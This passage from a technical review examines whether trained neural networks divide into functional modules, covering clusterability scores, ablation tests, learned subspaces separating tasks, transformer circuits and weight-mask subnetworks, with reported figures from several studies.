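They also built tasks that seemed to call for separate parts. In the "halves" tasks, each input showed two images side by side. In the same-class task, both images belonged to the same class, so the network only needed to read one. In the adding task, the classes were independent, and the network had to add their numbers and give the last digit of the sum. It could do this by processing each image separately and then combining the results. For unpruned networks trained on digits, the n-cut on the adding task was 9.87, against 10.31 for the shuffles, and all five networks had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. On the same-class task it was 10.04 against 10.10, and two of the five networks had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. With clothing images, the adding task again produced the larger gap between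 networks and shuffles, but its n-cuts were slightly higher than those of the same-class task. Only clusterability relative to the shuffles was therefore higher on the adding task for both kinds of image. The n-cut also does not measure whether the clusters matched the two images.

The result was stronger for networks that had to compute 512 polynomials built from eight shared terms, with an n-cut of 8.01 against 9.30 after pruning. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mix of the digits and pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. The n-cut fell between those of networks trained on either kind of picture alone, whereas it should have been lower than both if different regions of the network had specialised in different kinds.

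A control experiment used images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing, and training did not change their n-cuts before pruning. With 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label. After pruning, all ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions (8.75 against 9.15), a slightly wider gap than in the corresponding networks trained on digits. Clusters thus come with learning and do not follow automatically from gradient updates. But random labels have no natural sub-tasks, so a lower n-cut than the shuffled versions cannot by itself show that a network has divided its problem into meaningful parts.

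Convolutional networks were less consistent. Versions of VGG, a standard image-recognition design, typically showed no relative clusterability when trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With neither dropout nor pruning, the n-cut was 8.19, while the shuffles averaged 3.82. With both, the n-cut was 6.34 and the shuffles averaged 7.98, and all five networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffle. When an L2 penalty was added to that combination, four of five did. Filan and colleagues point out that dropout was standard practice for such networks and pruning was not. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), only one CIFAR-10 network in ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles.

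Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, did better. Without any special training, each was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

### A reliable effect can be a small one

One of those six networks, ResNet-50, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The network is dozens of standard deviations below that average, so chance can't explain the difference. But the difference is small. In the network, 34.4% of link strength leaves a cluster, compared with 34.9% in the shuffles. The gap was larger for VGG-16, another of the six, at 65% compared with 68%. The shuffle test establishes that training arranged the weights, but it gives little information about how separate the clusters are.

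The low absolute scores of some large networks also need careful interpretation. In Inception-V3 only about 24% of the link strength left a cluster, but the same was true of its shuffles. Shuffling within layers keeps the network's overall layout, which in Inception includes parallel branches built in by its designers. Depth can lower the score too. Links mostly join neighbouring layers, so a cluster of several consecutive layers loses link strength only at its two ends. This may explain why the multilayer perceptrons were no more clustered than their shuffles when Filan and colleagues asked for two clusters instead of twelve. The n-cut was then about 0.32, whereas two halves running side by side through an unstructured network would score about 1, so the algorithm had probably separated early layers from late ones.

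Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, dropped the shuffles and asked how much of a layer's weight stays inside clusters. Their score is the share of squared weight:

C = Σ Wᵢⱼ² (i and j in the same cluster) / Σ Wᵢⱼ² (all i and j)

For the good division of the four-neuron network, C = (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. With k equal clusters and no structure, C is about 1/k. Because C squares the weights, strong links count for more than they do in the n-cut, where 25% of the weight crossed the boundary.

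In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, C was about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Golechha and colleagues call such clusters highly enmeshed. Even 0.6 may overstate the network's modularity, because spectral clustering does not make the clusters equal in size. Two clusters holding 72% and 28% of the neurons on each side of a layer would score about 0.6 even if the network had no structure. In Pythia-70m, a small open language model, C was 0.60 with two clusters, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight. The last two values are slightly below the chance levels of 0.25 and 0.125.

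These numbers are compatible with the earlier ones, and the 2020 version of Filan's work had already described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The absolute figure matters more for studying one part of a network in isolation, because a part can't be understood without the rest of the network if two-thirds of its link strength connects it to the rest.

### Whether the clusters have functions

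Weakly separated clusters could still have distinct functions. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by silencing parts of clusters. They divided small networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet networks into 32, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of equally many neurons from the same layer. A piece counted as important if silencing it reduced accuracy more than silencing the random groups did.

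They summarised the comparisons with two measures. The Fisher statistic combines the ranks of all the pieces among their random groups, and is 0.98 if the clusters are no better than random. A few extreme pieces can push it up. The effect measure describes the typical piece. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from silencing a piece and μ is the average damage from silencing its random groups, so 1 means no difference.

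In VGG-16 on ImageNet, clustering by weights gave a Fisher statistic of 2.54 and an effect measure of 1.21, meaning that disabling a cluster did roughly one and a half times as much damage as disabling a random group of neurons. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the Fisher statistic was 1.50 and the effect measure was 0.68. A minority of clusters there mattered a great deal, but disabling a typical one did only about half as much damage as disabling a random group.

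A group of neurons can be important without having a specific job, since every function may depend on it. Hod and colleagues therefore looked at coherence, meaning whether a group's neurons belong together. One test, the closest in this line of work to looking for a dissociation between functions, measured how unevenly the damage from silencing a group fell on different classes of image. If a group served mainly to recognise dogs, silencing it should hurt recognition of dogs and spare cars. The effect measure was below 1 for every network and every clustering method, meaning that silencing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than silencing a random group. This is the opposite of what specialised clusters should produce, and it held even for VGG-16, where the total damage from the clusters was larger.

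The clusters did better on another test of coherence, in which Hod and colleagues used gradient steps to construct an image that excited each group of neurons as strongly as possible. If a single image can excite all the neurons in a group, they probably respond to related features. For VGG-16, weight-based clusters beat random groups by roughly 10 to 15%. The clusters may therefore correspond to something like shapes or textures that many classes share, but the study didn't identify the actual sub-task of any cluster.

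Casper, Hod and colleagues, in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, which combines the two lines of work, call image networks "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), is more cautious, which fits the numbers better. It says that some but not all of the groups that clustering finds are important and coherent.

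### Clustering by activity

The weight graph has no links within a layer, so two neurons in the same layer can look related only through their neighbours. Clustering by activity avoids this because it can link any two neurons, whether or not a weight connects them. Hod and colleagues also ran their tests on graphs in which the strength of the link between two neurons was the squared correlation of their activity over many images.

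On CIFAR-10, an optimised image excited activity-based clusters about twice as strongly as random groups, while weight-based clusters did no better than random or only slightly better. Part of that advantage comes from the method, since neurons grouped for responding together will respond together to a well-chosen image. Across all the networks and tests, Hod and colleagues found that neither weights nor activity gave clearly better results. This is a point in favour of the weight graph, which requires no data.

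Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, examined what it means for two neurons to do similar things. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that learned the task adequately. For each hidden layer, they measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in several ways. Two of the measures were upstream, based on whether the neurons' activities vary together across images and whether the neurons are sensitive to the same changes in the input. Two were downstream, based on whether the neurons push the outputs in the same directions and whether the effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other. For each measure, they searched for the clusters with the highest Q, the structural modularity score described earlier, applied here to similarities instead of connections.

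Clusters found with different upstream measures mostly matched each other, and so did clusters found with different downstream measures, but upstream clusters hardly matched downstream ones. Untrained networks showed the same mismatch, and training reduced it only slightly.

The neurons that detect food may not be the ones that jointly push an agent toward eating. A method that groups neurons by what they respond to could therefore find a "food" cluster that feeds many unrelated decisions. A value fragment ranks outcomes, so the relevant grouping is by downstream effect, which activity recordings alone cannot show.

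Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised Q far more than L1 or L2 penalties did. They had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would spread each function over many neurons. Instead, groups of neurons became near-copies of one another, perhaps because one copy can fill in when dropout switches another off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout increased clusterability in Filan and colleagues' networks. If so, some of the best scores in the table reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour. Redundancy can't explain all of the clusterability, because the perceptrons trained without dropout were also more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

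*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies the same kind of clustering to larger components, the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It links heads that communicate through at least one of three channels. The links joined 133 heads into one connected graph, which divided into five communities with a Q of 0.283. A random graph with the same number of nodes and links would be expected to reach a similar Q, so the score alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from the five induction heads, which help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. All five fell into the same community in each of ten runs from different random starts.

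### Training networks to have separate clusters

If natural clusters are too entangled to have clear functions, researchers can try to make them more separate and check whether functions appear. Filan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first was a penalty that lowers the smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, other than the one that is always zero. These eigenvalues are low when a graph is easy to divide, as in the four-neuron example, so lowering them encourages clusters. In small pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

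The second way changed only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6, and strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag to compensate. They then trained the networks as usual. For pruned perceptrons trained on digits, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with an average of 9.20 for the shuffles, with no loss of accuracy. The clusters survived training even though it didn't reward them, as one would expect if separation mostly doesn't affect the loss. The same method had little effect in convolutional networks.

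Golechha and colleagues added their score C to the training objective to reward the network for keeping weight inside clusters, which they fixed in advance as four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. Using gradient-based clustering to choose the clusters instead gave no lasting advantage. Training with this clusterability penalty can achieve almost any degree of separation. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly with every component fully separated, and its internal representations suggest that it used the same algorithm as an ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, two rounds of further training raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters.

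In principle, separating a layer into blocks reduces the number of features it can represent. A layer of n neurons has room for roughly eⁿ nearly perpendicular directions, ignoring a constant in the exponent. If each feature must stay within one of k blocks, the total is only about k·e^(n/k). Golechha and colleagues present this as a benefit because researchers have a smaller space to search. It also leaves less room for superposition, which a large model may need.

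The clearest gain was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections one by one for as long as the network could still recognise that class, then counted the parameters that remained. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the separated network's. By their count, the penalty acted directly on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. Deleting those cannot account for the difference, so training must have reorganised the rest.

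Separating the clusters did not make them more specialised, however. Golechha and colleagues tested each cluster by silencing the other three and, separately, by silencing it alone. In the separated CIFAR-10 network, one cluster looked like a functional module for trucks, because it could recognise them by itself and the network failed on them without it. But clusters in the ordinary network specialised in particular classes to about the same extent. This agrees with what Rossigneux and Haroun found for such a penalty.

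The results were even weaker for language models. Golechha and colleagues trained a model from Google's small Gemma family on chemistry questions sorted into categories. No cluster specialised in any category, with or without the penalty, and the separated model performed worse. In Pythia, clusters from separated and ordinary models behaved similarly, and a single cluster usually could not make the right prediction.

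The GPT-2 results are hard to interpret. Golechha and colleagues counted how many of the four clusters could each handle a given text alone. In their main text, they take the counts to mean that only one or two clusters could do so in the separated model, while three or four were interchangeable in the ordinary model. In their appendix, they interpret the same counts in the opposite way, with three clusters often sufficient in the separated model and none sufficient in the ordinary one. Only the first reading would suggest specialisation. In another test, on one layer, a single cluster of the separated GPT-2 failed on about 80% of the examples, considerably more than a cluster of the ordinary model did.

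These failures do not rule out functional modules in language models. The penalty separated only the multilayer perceptrons' matrices, so attention could still carry information between blocks. The experiments also tested only a few ways of dividing the work, such as by image class or branch of chemistry. Golechha and colleagues suspect that they looked at the wrong level of detail, and that clusters specialise only where features are localised in particular neurons. If a model spreads each feature over many neurons, any method that sorts whole neurons into groups will split features between groups.

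## Modules that are directions in activity, not groups of neurons

Functions that share neurons can still have separate directions in a layer's activity, as in the pair of neurons that stored a + b and a − b. In this section, a module is a subspace whose ablation damages only one function. Saha and colleagues developed a method for finding such subspaces, and in some recurrent networks it found modules where a search over neurons had found none.

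### Two signals that share both neurons

Suppose two neurons carry the signals a and b, rotated by about 37°:

h₁ = 0.8a − 0.6b

h₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b

If a = 2 and b = 1, the neurons' activities are 1 and 2. Later layers can recover a and b by rotating the activity back, which gives 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ = 2 and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ = 1. Silencing the first neuron changes the recovered values to 1.2 for a and 1.6 for b. We can remove only a by rotating the activity back, setting the first coordinate to zero and rotating forward again. The neurons' activities become −0.6 and 0.8, and the formulas give 0 for a and still 1 for b.

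This works because the directions of the two signals are perpendicular. If h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b, the activities are 2.6 and 0.8. The signals can still be recovered, as a = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and b = 1.25h₂, but a rotation can only produce perpendicular axes. If one axis follows a's direction, the axes are the two neurons. Silencing the second neuron then removes b but also changes the estimate of a from 2 to 2.6. A more general linear map avoids this by using h₁ − 0.75h₂ and 1.25h₂ as its two coordinates. Setting the second coordinate to zero and mapping back gives activities of 2 and 0, which removes b and leaves a unchanged.

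### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues apply the same idea to a layer with D neurons. They multiply its activity h by a D × D matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first block should carry function A and the second function B. The third, the residual, holds everything else. Ablating A means setting z_A to zero and applying the inverse of Q to turn the result back into neural activity.

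They define three levels of modularity by the restrictions on Q. At the unit level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons. At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the activity, as in the first example. At the linear level, Q may be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the most the matrix stretches any direction divided by the least. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the map in the second example has a condition number of 2. The limit excludes maps that separate nearly parallel directions by extreme stretching, which also magnifies noise. The levels are nested because every reordering of neurons is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is invertible with a condition number of 1. The strictest level at which the two functions can be separated shows how the network has arranged them.

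Saha and colleagues train Q in one of two ways. For recurrent networks, whose tasks have known answers, they train it together with two linear readouts. One readout must produce task A's answers from z_A alone, and the other must produce task B's answers from z_B alone. This objective allows z_A to also contain something that task B needs, so ablating z_A could still hurt performance on task B.

Pretrained image and language models have no such pair of tasks, so there the method uses matched examples. A sentence x has one partner x⁺ with the same meaning but different grammar, and another with the same grammar but a different meaning. The loss for the meaning subspace is

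L = −log [ exp(sim(z(x), z(x⁺))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z(x), z(xⱼ))/τ) ]

where sim measures similarity, the xⱼ are other sentences and τ is a constant. The loss falls as paraphrases become more similar to each other than to unrelated sentences. A second loss does the same for grammar in the other subspace.

### Recurrent networks with many tasks

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes earlier work by Yang and colleagues in which a single recurrent network learned 20 related tasks. Silencing a cluster of its neurons impaired performance on the tasks that shared a particular computation, but not on the others. Such clusters appeared in networks that used the softplus activation function, ln(1 + eˣ), whose output is always positive. Networks that used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, seemed to have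 no modular structure.

Driscoll and colleagues trained similar networks on 15 tasks and studied what the clusters do. For example, a network used the same ring of stable states to remember a direction in several tasks. When the researchers silenced a cluster involved in delayed responses, performance dropped only on tasks with a delayed response. The modules therefore corresponded to steps that tasks have in common rather than to whole tasks. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared such steps, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing.

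In the tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues found a similar grouping of computations, but the groups did not correspond to separate sets of neurons. They suggest that training moves computations that would interfere into perpendicular subspaces. If activity cannot be negative, two perpendicular patterns cannot share a neuron, because their dot product is a sum of terms that are each zero or positive, and it is zero only if every term is zero. The rotated example above needs a value of −0.6, which a tanh neuron can produce but a softplus neuron cannot. A softplus neuron could represent negative values as dips below a raised baseline, but Driscoll and colleagues also penalised activity, which discourages a raised baseline.

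The evidence for hidden groups in tanh networks came from correlations. Saha and colleagues tested the idea by ablation, in networks of 256 neurons that performed 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy. They chose two tasks with no computation in common. In Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it must report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger.

They first measured how each neuron divides its activity between the two tasks:

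FTV = (V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B)

V_A and V_B are the variances of the neuron's activity across trials of task A and task B. The value is 1 or −1 for a neuron that varies in only one task and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A neuron counts as specialised if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this measure, 74% of the neurons in the softplus network were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

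To score the ablations, Saha and colleagues use a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

Each Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task an ablation is meant to damage, and each Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger collateral drop, so a strong effect from one ablation cannot make up for a weak effect from the other.

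In another of their experiments, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicated which to report. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026. Subtracting the larger collateral drop from the smaller intended drop gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. A perfect dissociation would score only 0.372, because a network reduced to guessing between two answers is still right half the time.

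For Anti and DM1, a response counts as correct if it falls within 36° of the target, so random responses would be correct a fifth of the time. The index could therefore reach almost 0.8 if the ablations left the network responding at random.

| Network | Groups of neurons | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The first column shows the scores when neurons are assigned to tasks by their FTV. A direct search for the best assignment in the tanh network raised its score only to 0.08. None of the ways Saha and colleagues tried to divide the neurons in that network came close to separating the tasks, while a rotation separated them fairly well.

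Motion and colour required the more flexible linear map. Neither groups of neurons nor a rotation gave an index noticeably above zero at any subspace size tested. This experiment resembles competing values more closely than Anti and DM1 do, because both kinds of evidence bear on one left-or-right choice. But it is a much easier case than hunger and thirst, because an outside signal indicates which kind of evidence counts.

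### Content and style, syntax and semantics

In image models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate content (what a picture shows and how it is laid out) from style (its texture, colours and brushwork). They trained Q on 800 photographs, each repainted in 800 styles. The test set had 100 new photographs, each repainted in 100 new styles, so every test image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

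Style and content selectivity are calculated from each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. Style selectivity is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. Content selectivity is the share with the same content in the content subspace, divided by that share in the style subspace. A value of 1 means no separation. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, reordering the neurons gave 1.1 for style and 1.0 for content. A rotation gave 7.2 and 2.6, and an invertible map gave 16.1 and 5.3. The shares can't be recovered from these ratios, since 80% against 5% and 32% against 2% both give 16.

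Most of the other image models followed the same pattern. In ResNets, an older family, neither ratio rose far above 1 with any kind of map. The subspaces also worked on pictures that combine one thing's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The content subspace found images with a matching shape and the style subspace found images with a matching texture, although the content subspace also matched texture well.

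For language models, the two functions were syntax (grammatical structure) and semantics (meaning). The test used 627 sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences on the same grammatical template. The syntax score compares how often searches in each subspace find a same-template sentence. It is the difference between the syntactic subspace's rate and the semantic subspace's rate, divided by the syntactic subspace's rate. The semantics score is calculated the same way, but with paraphrases and with the two subspaces swapped. The results below count only the single nearest neighbour.

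| Model | Score | Reordered neurons | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M | Semantics | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Semantics | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

A score of 0.95 means the semantic subspace found same-template sentences only a twentieth as often as the syntactic one did. Shared words may account for some of the separation. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share many words. They report little overlap between same-template sentences, but their published examples repeat words such as "through", "their" and "when" in similar places.

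A greater weakness is that these tests retrieve information from a subspace but don't damage the subspace, so they show what information it contains but not whether the model uses that information. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each accounted for about three-quarters of the variance, and the two were almost perpendicular. Yet ablating either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks' decisions depended on subspaces with more dimensions. By the standard of this section, the recurrent networks have modules, and the image and language models have subspaces that might turn out to be modules.

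Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, came somewhat closer to an ablation test, in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They did not train a map. To isolate a sentence's syntax, they averaged the model's activity over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that the differing meanings largely cancelled out. To isolate its meaning, they averaged over translations into six languages. They then removed the part of the sentence's activity x that lay along the average s:

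x − (x·s/|s|²)s

Two simple tests show the effect. One measures how well a linear classifier identifies the grammatical template, and the other how often the right paraphrase is among the three most similar sentences. Each figure is for the best layer.

| Removed from the activity | Template identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Syntax | 10% | 90% |

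Removing the averages of unrelated sentences had little effect on either test. The table has the form of a double dissociation, but it concerns what can be read from the activity, not what the model can do. A broader measure, which compares the neighbourhoods of matched sentences, gave a less symmetrical result. Removing meaning left syntactic similarity almost unchanged, but removing syntax clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that meaning depends on, such as which noun goes with which verb.

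The method uses plain averages, so an overly flexible map cannot explain the separation. But the direction it removes differs from sentence to sentence, so the result does not establish one fixed syntactic subspace for all sentences. The two averages together accounted for at most about 40% of the activity's squared length in the middle layers, and the sentences had no more than ten words. Acevedo and colleagues did not intervene while the model was generating text, so it remains unknown whether removing its syntax would make it write ungrammatically.

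### Whether the map creates the separation

A matrix Q for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable entries, which might be enough to divide any two functions. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. For each network they also tried 100 random maps that stretched activity by the same amounts but in other directions, and these averaged 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010.

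The method also found no separate modules where there should be none. DM1 has a variant with a delay between the two stimuli and another in which the network must ignore some of the input. Both involve the same comparison as DM1. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for DM1 and either variant was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought both selectivity ratios down to about 1. The method could not separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, because the content determines the digit.

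These controls make it unlikely that the modules are artifacts of the linear maps, but the maps must be linear for this evidence to hold. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex non-linear maps could match a network's activity almost perfectly to a proposed algorithm, even if the network could not perform the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained network. Even linear maps can be extreme, and some of the successful ones for image models had condition numbers of around 10,000.

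A learned subspace can also influence behaviour without being the part the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with its value from another input. Patching a subspace can activate an otherwise dormant pathway, which changes the output as if the researcher had altered the intended feature.

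The size of a learned direction's effect can also be misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole state of a layer. In one small language model reading film reviews, patching a single direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. The paper proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole. If the direction contributes 3 and the whole contributes 1, the rest must contribute −2. The direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the parts that move the answer the opposite way, so the larger effect is not evidence that it isolates the concept more cleanly. The excess largely disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole state instead of to produce the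 largest possible effect.

Neither result directly refutes the recurrent-network experiments, which set subspaces to zero instead of patching them and check that the other task survives. But Saha and colleagues selected for large effects to some extent, because they regularly estimated the selective damage during training and kept the version of Q that caused the most. They calculated the final index on new trials, which guards against chance results but not against a preference for directions with unusually strong effects. The finding that the two tasks can be damaged separately is therefore more secure than the exact figures or the modest advantage of 0.47 over 0.37.

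### What a pair of subspaces leaves out

Ablating the residual in the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy from 87% to about 72% on both tasks. Saha and colleagues conclude that it contains or supports information useful to both, either because the tasks share that information or because the residual duplicates what the two subspaces hold. The motion subspace is necessary for judging motion, but the networks also relied on the residual. Driscoll and colleagues' shared memory ring is an example of machinery that several tasks can use.

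The method also separates only two functions at a time, and being able to separate every pair would not guarantee being able to separate all of them at once. In the pentagon of five features, an invertible map can give any two features an axis each, but the other three will then have components along both axes, so ablating either axis damages all three. The index for Anti and DM1 measures damage only to those two tasks, not to the other nine the network had learned. For an agent with many concerns, one would have to ablate the subspace for one concern and check for damage to all the others.

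## Circuits inside trained transformers

Saha and colleagues looked for subspaces within one layer, but most of what a transformer does takes several layers. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, from input to output. Researchers usually check that the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself and that the behaviour fails without it. A circuit that passes both checks could still carry out many other behaviours, in which case it would not be a functional module.

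### Finding a circuit

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) explains the standard procedure for finding circuits using the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", which a language model should continue with a plural verb such as "are". The procedure treats the transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Each node has an edge to every later node because the residual stream connects them.

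The researcher picks a second sentence that differs as little as possible but needs a different answer, here "The key on the cabinet", and a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. Activation patching runs the model on the first sentence but replaces one component's activity with its activity on the second. If the score changes, the component carried information about the difference between the sentences. Unlike setting activity to zero, patching gives later layers realistic input. It misses components that do the same thing on both sentences, such as any that signal that a verb comes next.

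A large model has too many edges to patch one at a time, so researchers estimate the effects. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's activity on the first and second sentences, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the score with respect to v's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge. Hanna and colleagues use a more accurate version that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

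They then keep the edges with the largest effects, patch all the others, and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅)/(m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's score on the first sentence, m_∅ is its score on the second, and m_C is its score when only the circuit keeps its original activity. If these are 0.8, −0.7 and 0.5, then F = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this circuit contained 0.71% of the model's edges for verb agreement and 3.00% for a question about the colour of an object.

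### An early circuit and its corrections

One of the best-known circuits completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In simplified form, the circuit works in three steps:

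1. Early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Heads in the middle layers, called S-inhibition heads, use this to suppress "John", the subject of the sentence.
3. Late heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

The model itself is far from perfect at this. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), it got 79.7% of such sentences right.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported that their tests left gaps in the explanation, and later work has weakened the idea that a task has a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. It measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model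 and the kind of variation. The choice of method matters even more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two automated methods to the same tasks and models, and the components of the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 by the same measure.

### Subnetworks found by weight masks

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units, because two functions can pass through the same neuron and use different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore searched for subnetworks one weight at a time. They froze a trained network and gave each weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ that is either 0 or 1, so that the network uses bᵢwᵢ. The probability that a switch is on is σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), and it starts at 0.9. Gradient descent then adjusts only the numbers lᵢ to lower

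task loss + α Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every switch toward off, so a weight stays on only if the chosen task needs it. At the end, weights with a probability above one half form the mask. Each switch is either fully on or fully off because rescaling weights could create a function the network never learned.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. They presented one pair of numbers at a time, so the two sums never needed the same neurons at once, and the network could have used the same weights for both. The table shows the feedforward network's accuracy.

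| Weights in use | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only the mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clear double dissociation, and the dissociation was even sharper in recurrent networks. But both modules perform addition, which the network had learned twice.

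A second experiment reversed the arrangement by having the network either add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra input specifying which to perform. The two masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, so the operations were partly separate. With the mask for one operation applied, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

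Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the functions are alike. They attribute this to ordinary networks having no separate machinery for routing. To reuse one adder, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers into the same format, using weights that also transform the data, and training rarely finds such a solution. If the same holds for an agent's concerns, those with separate inputs should stay separate early on and mix near the choice they share, as in the mouse.

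Csordás and colleagues also found weights that image-recognition networks needed for only one class. A mask trained on CIFAR-10 without one of the ten classes sharply reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found that removing clusters of neurons instead damaged performance evenly across classes. A mask can select any combination of weights, so it can find divisions that don't match any cluster. Training the mask may also exaggerate the division, because when the data contains no aeroplanes, removing anything that leads to the answer "aeroplane" lowers the loss. Csordás and colleagues guarded against the simplest version of this by preserving the final connections to the missing class.

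### Splitting the weights themselves

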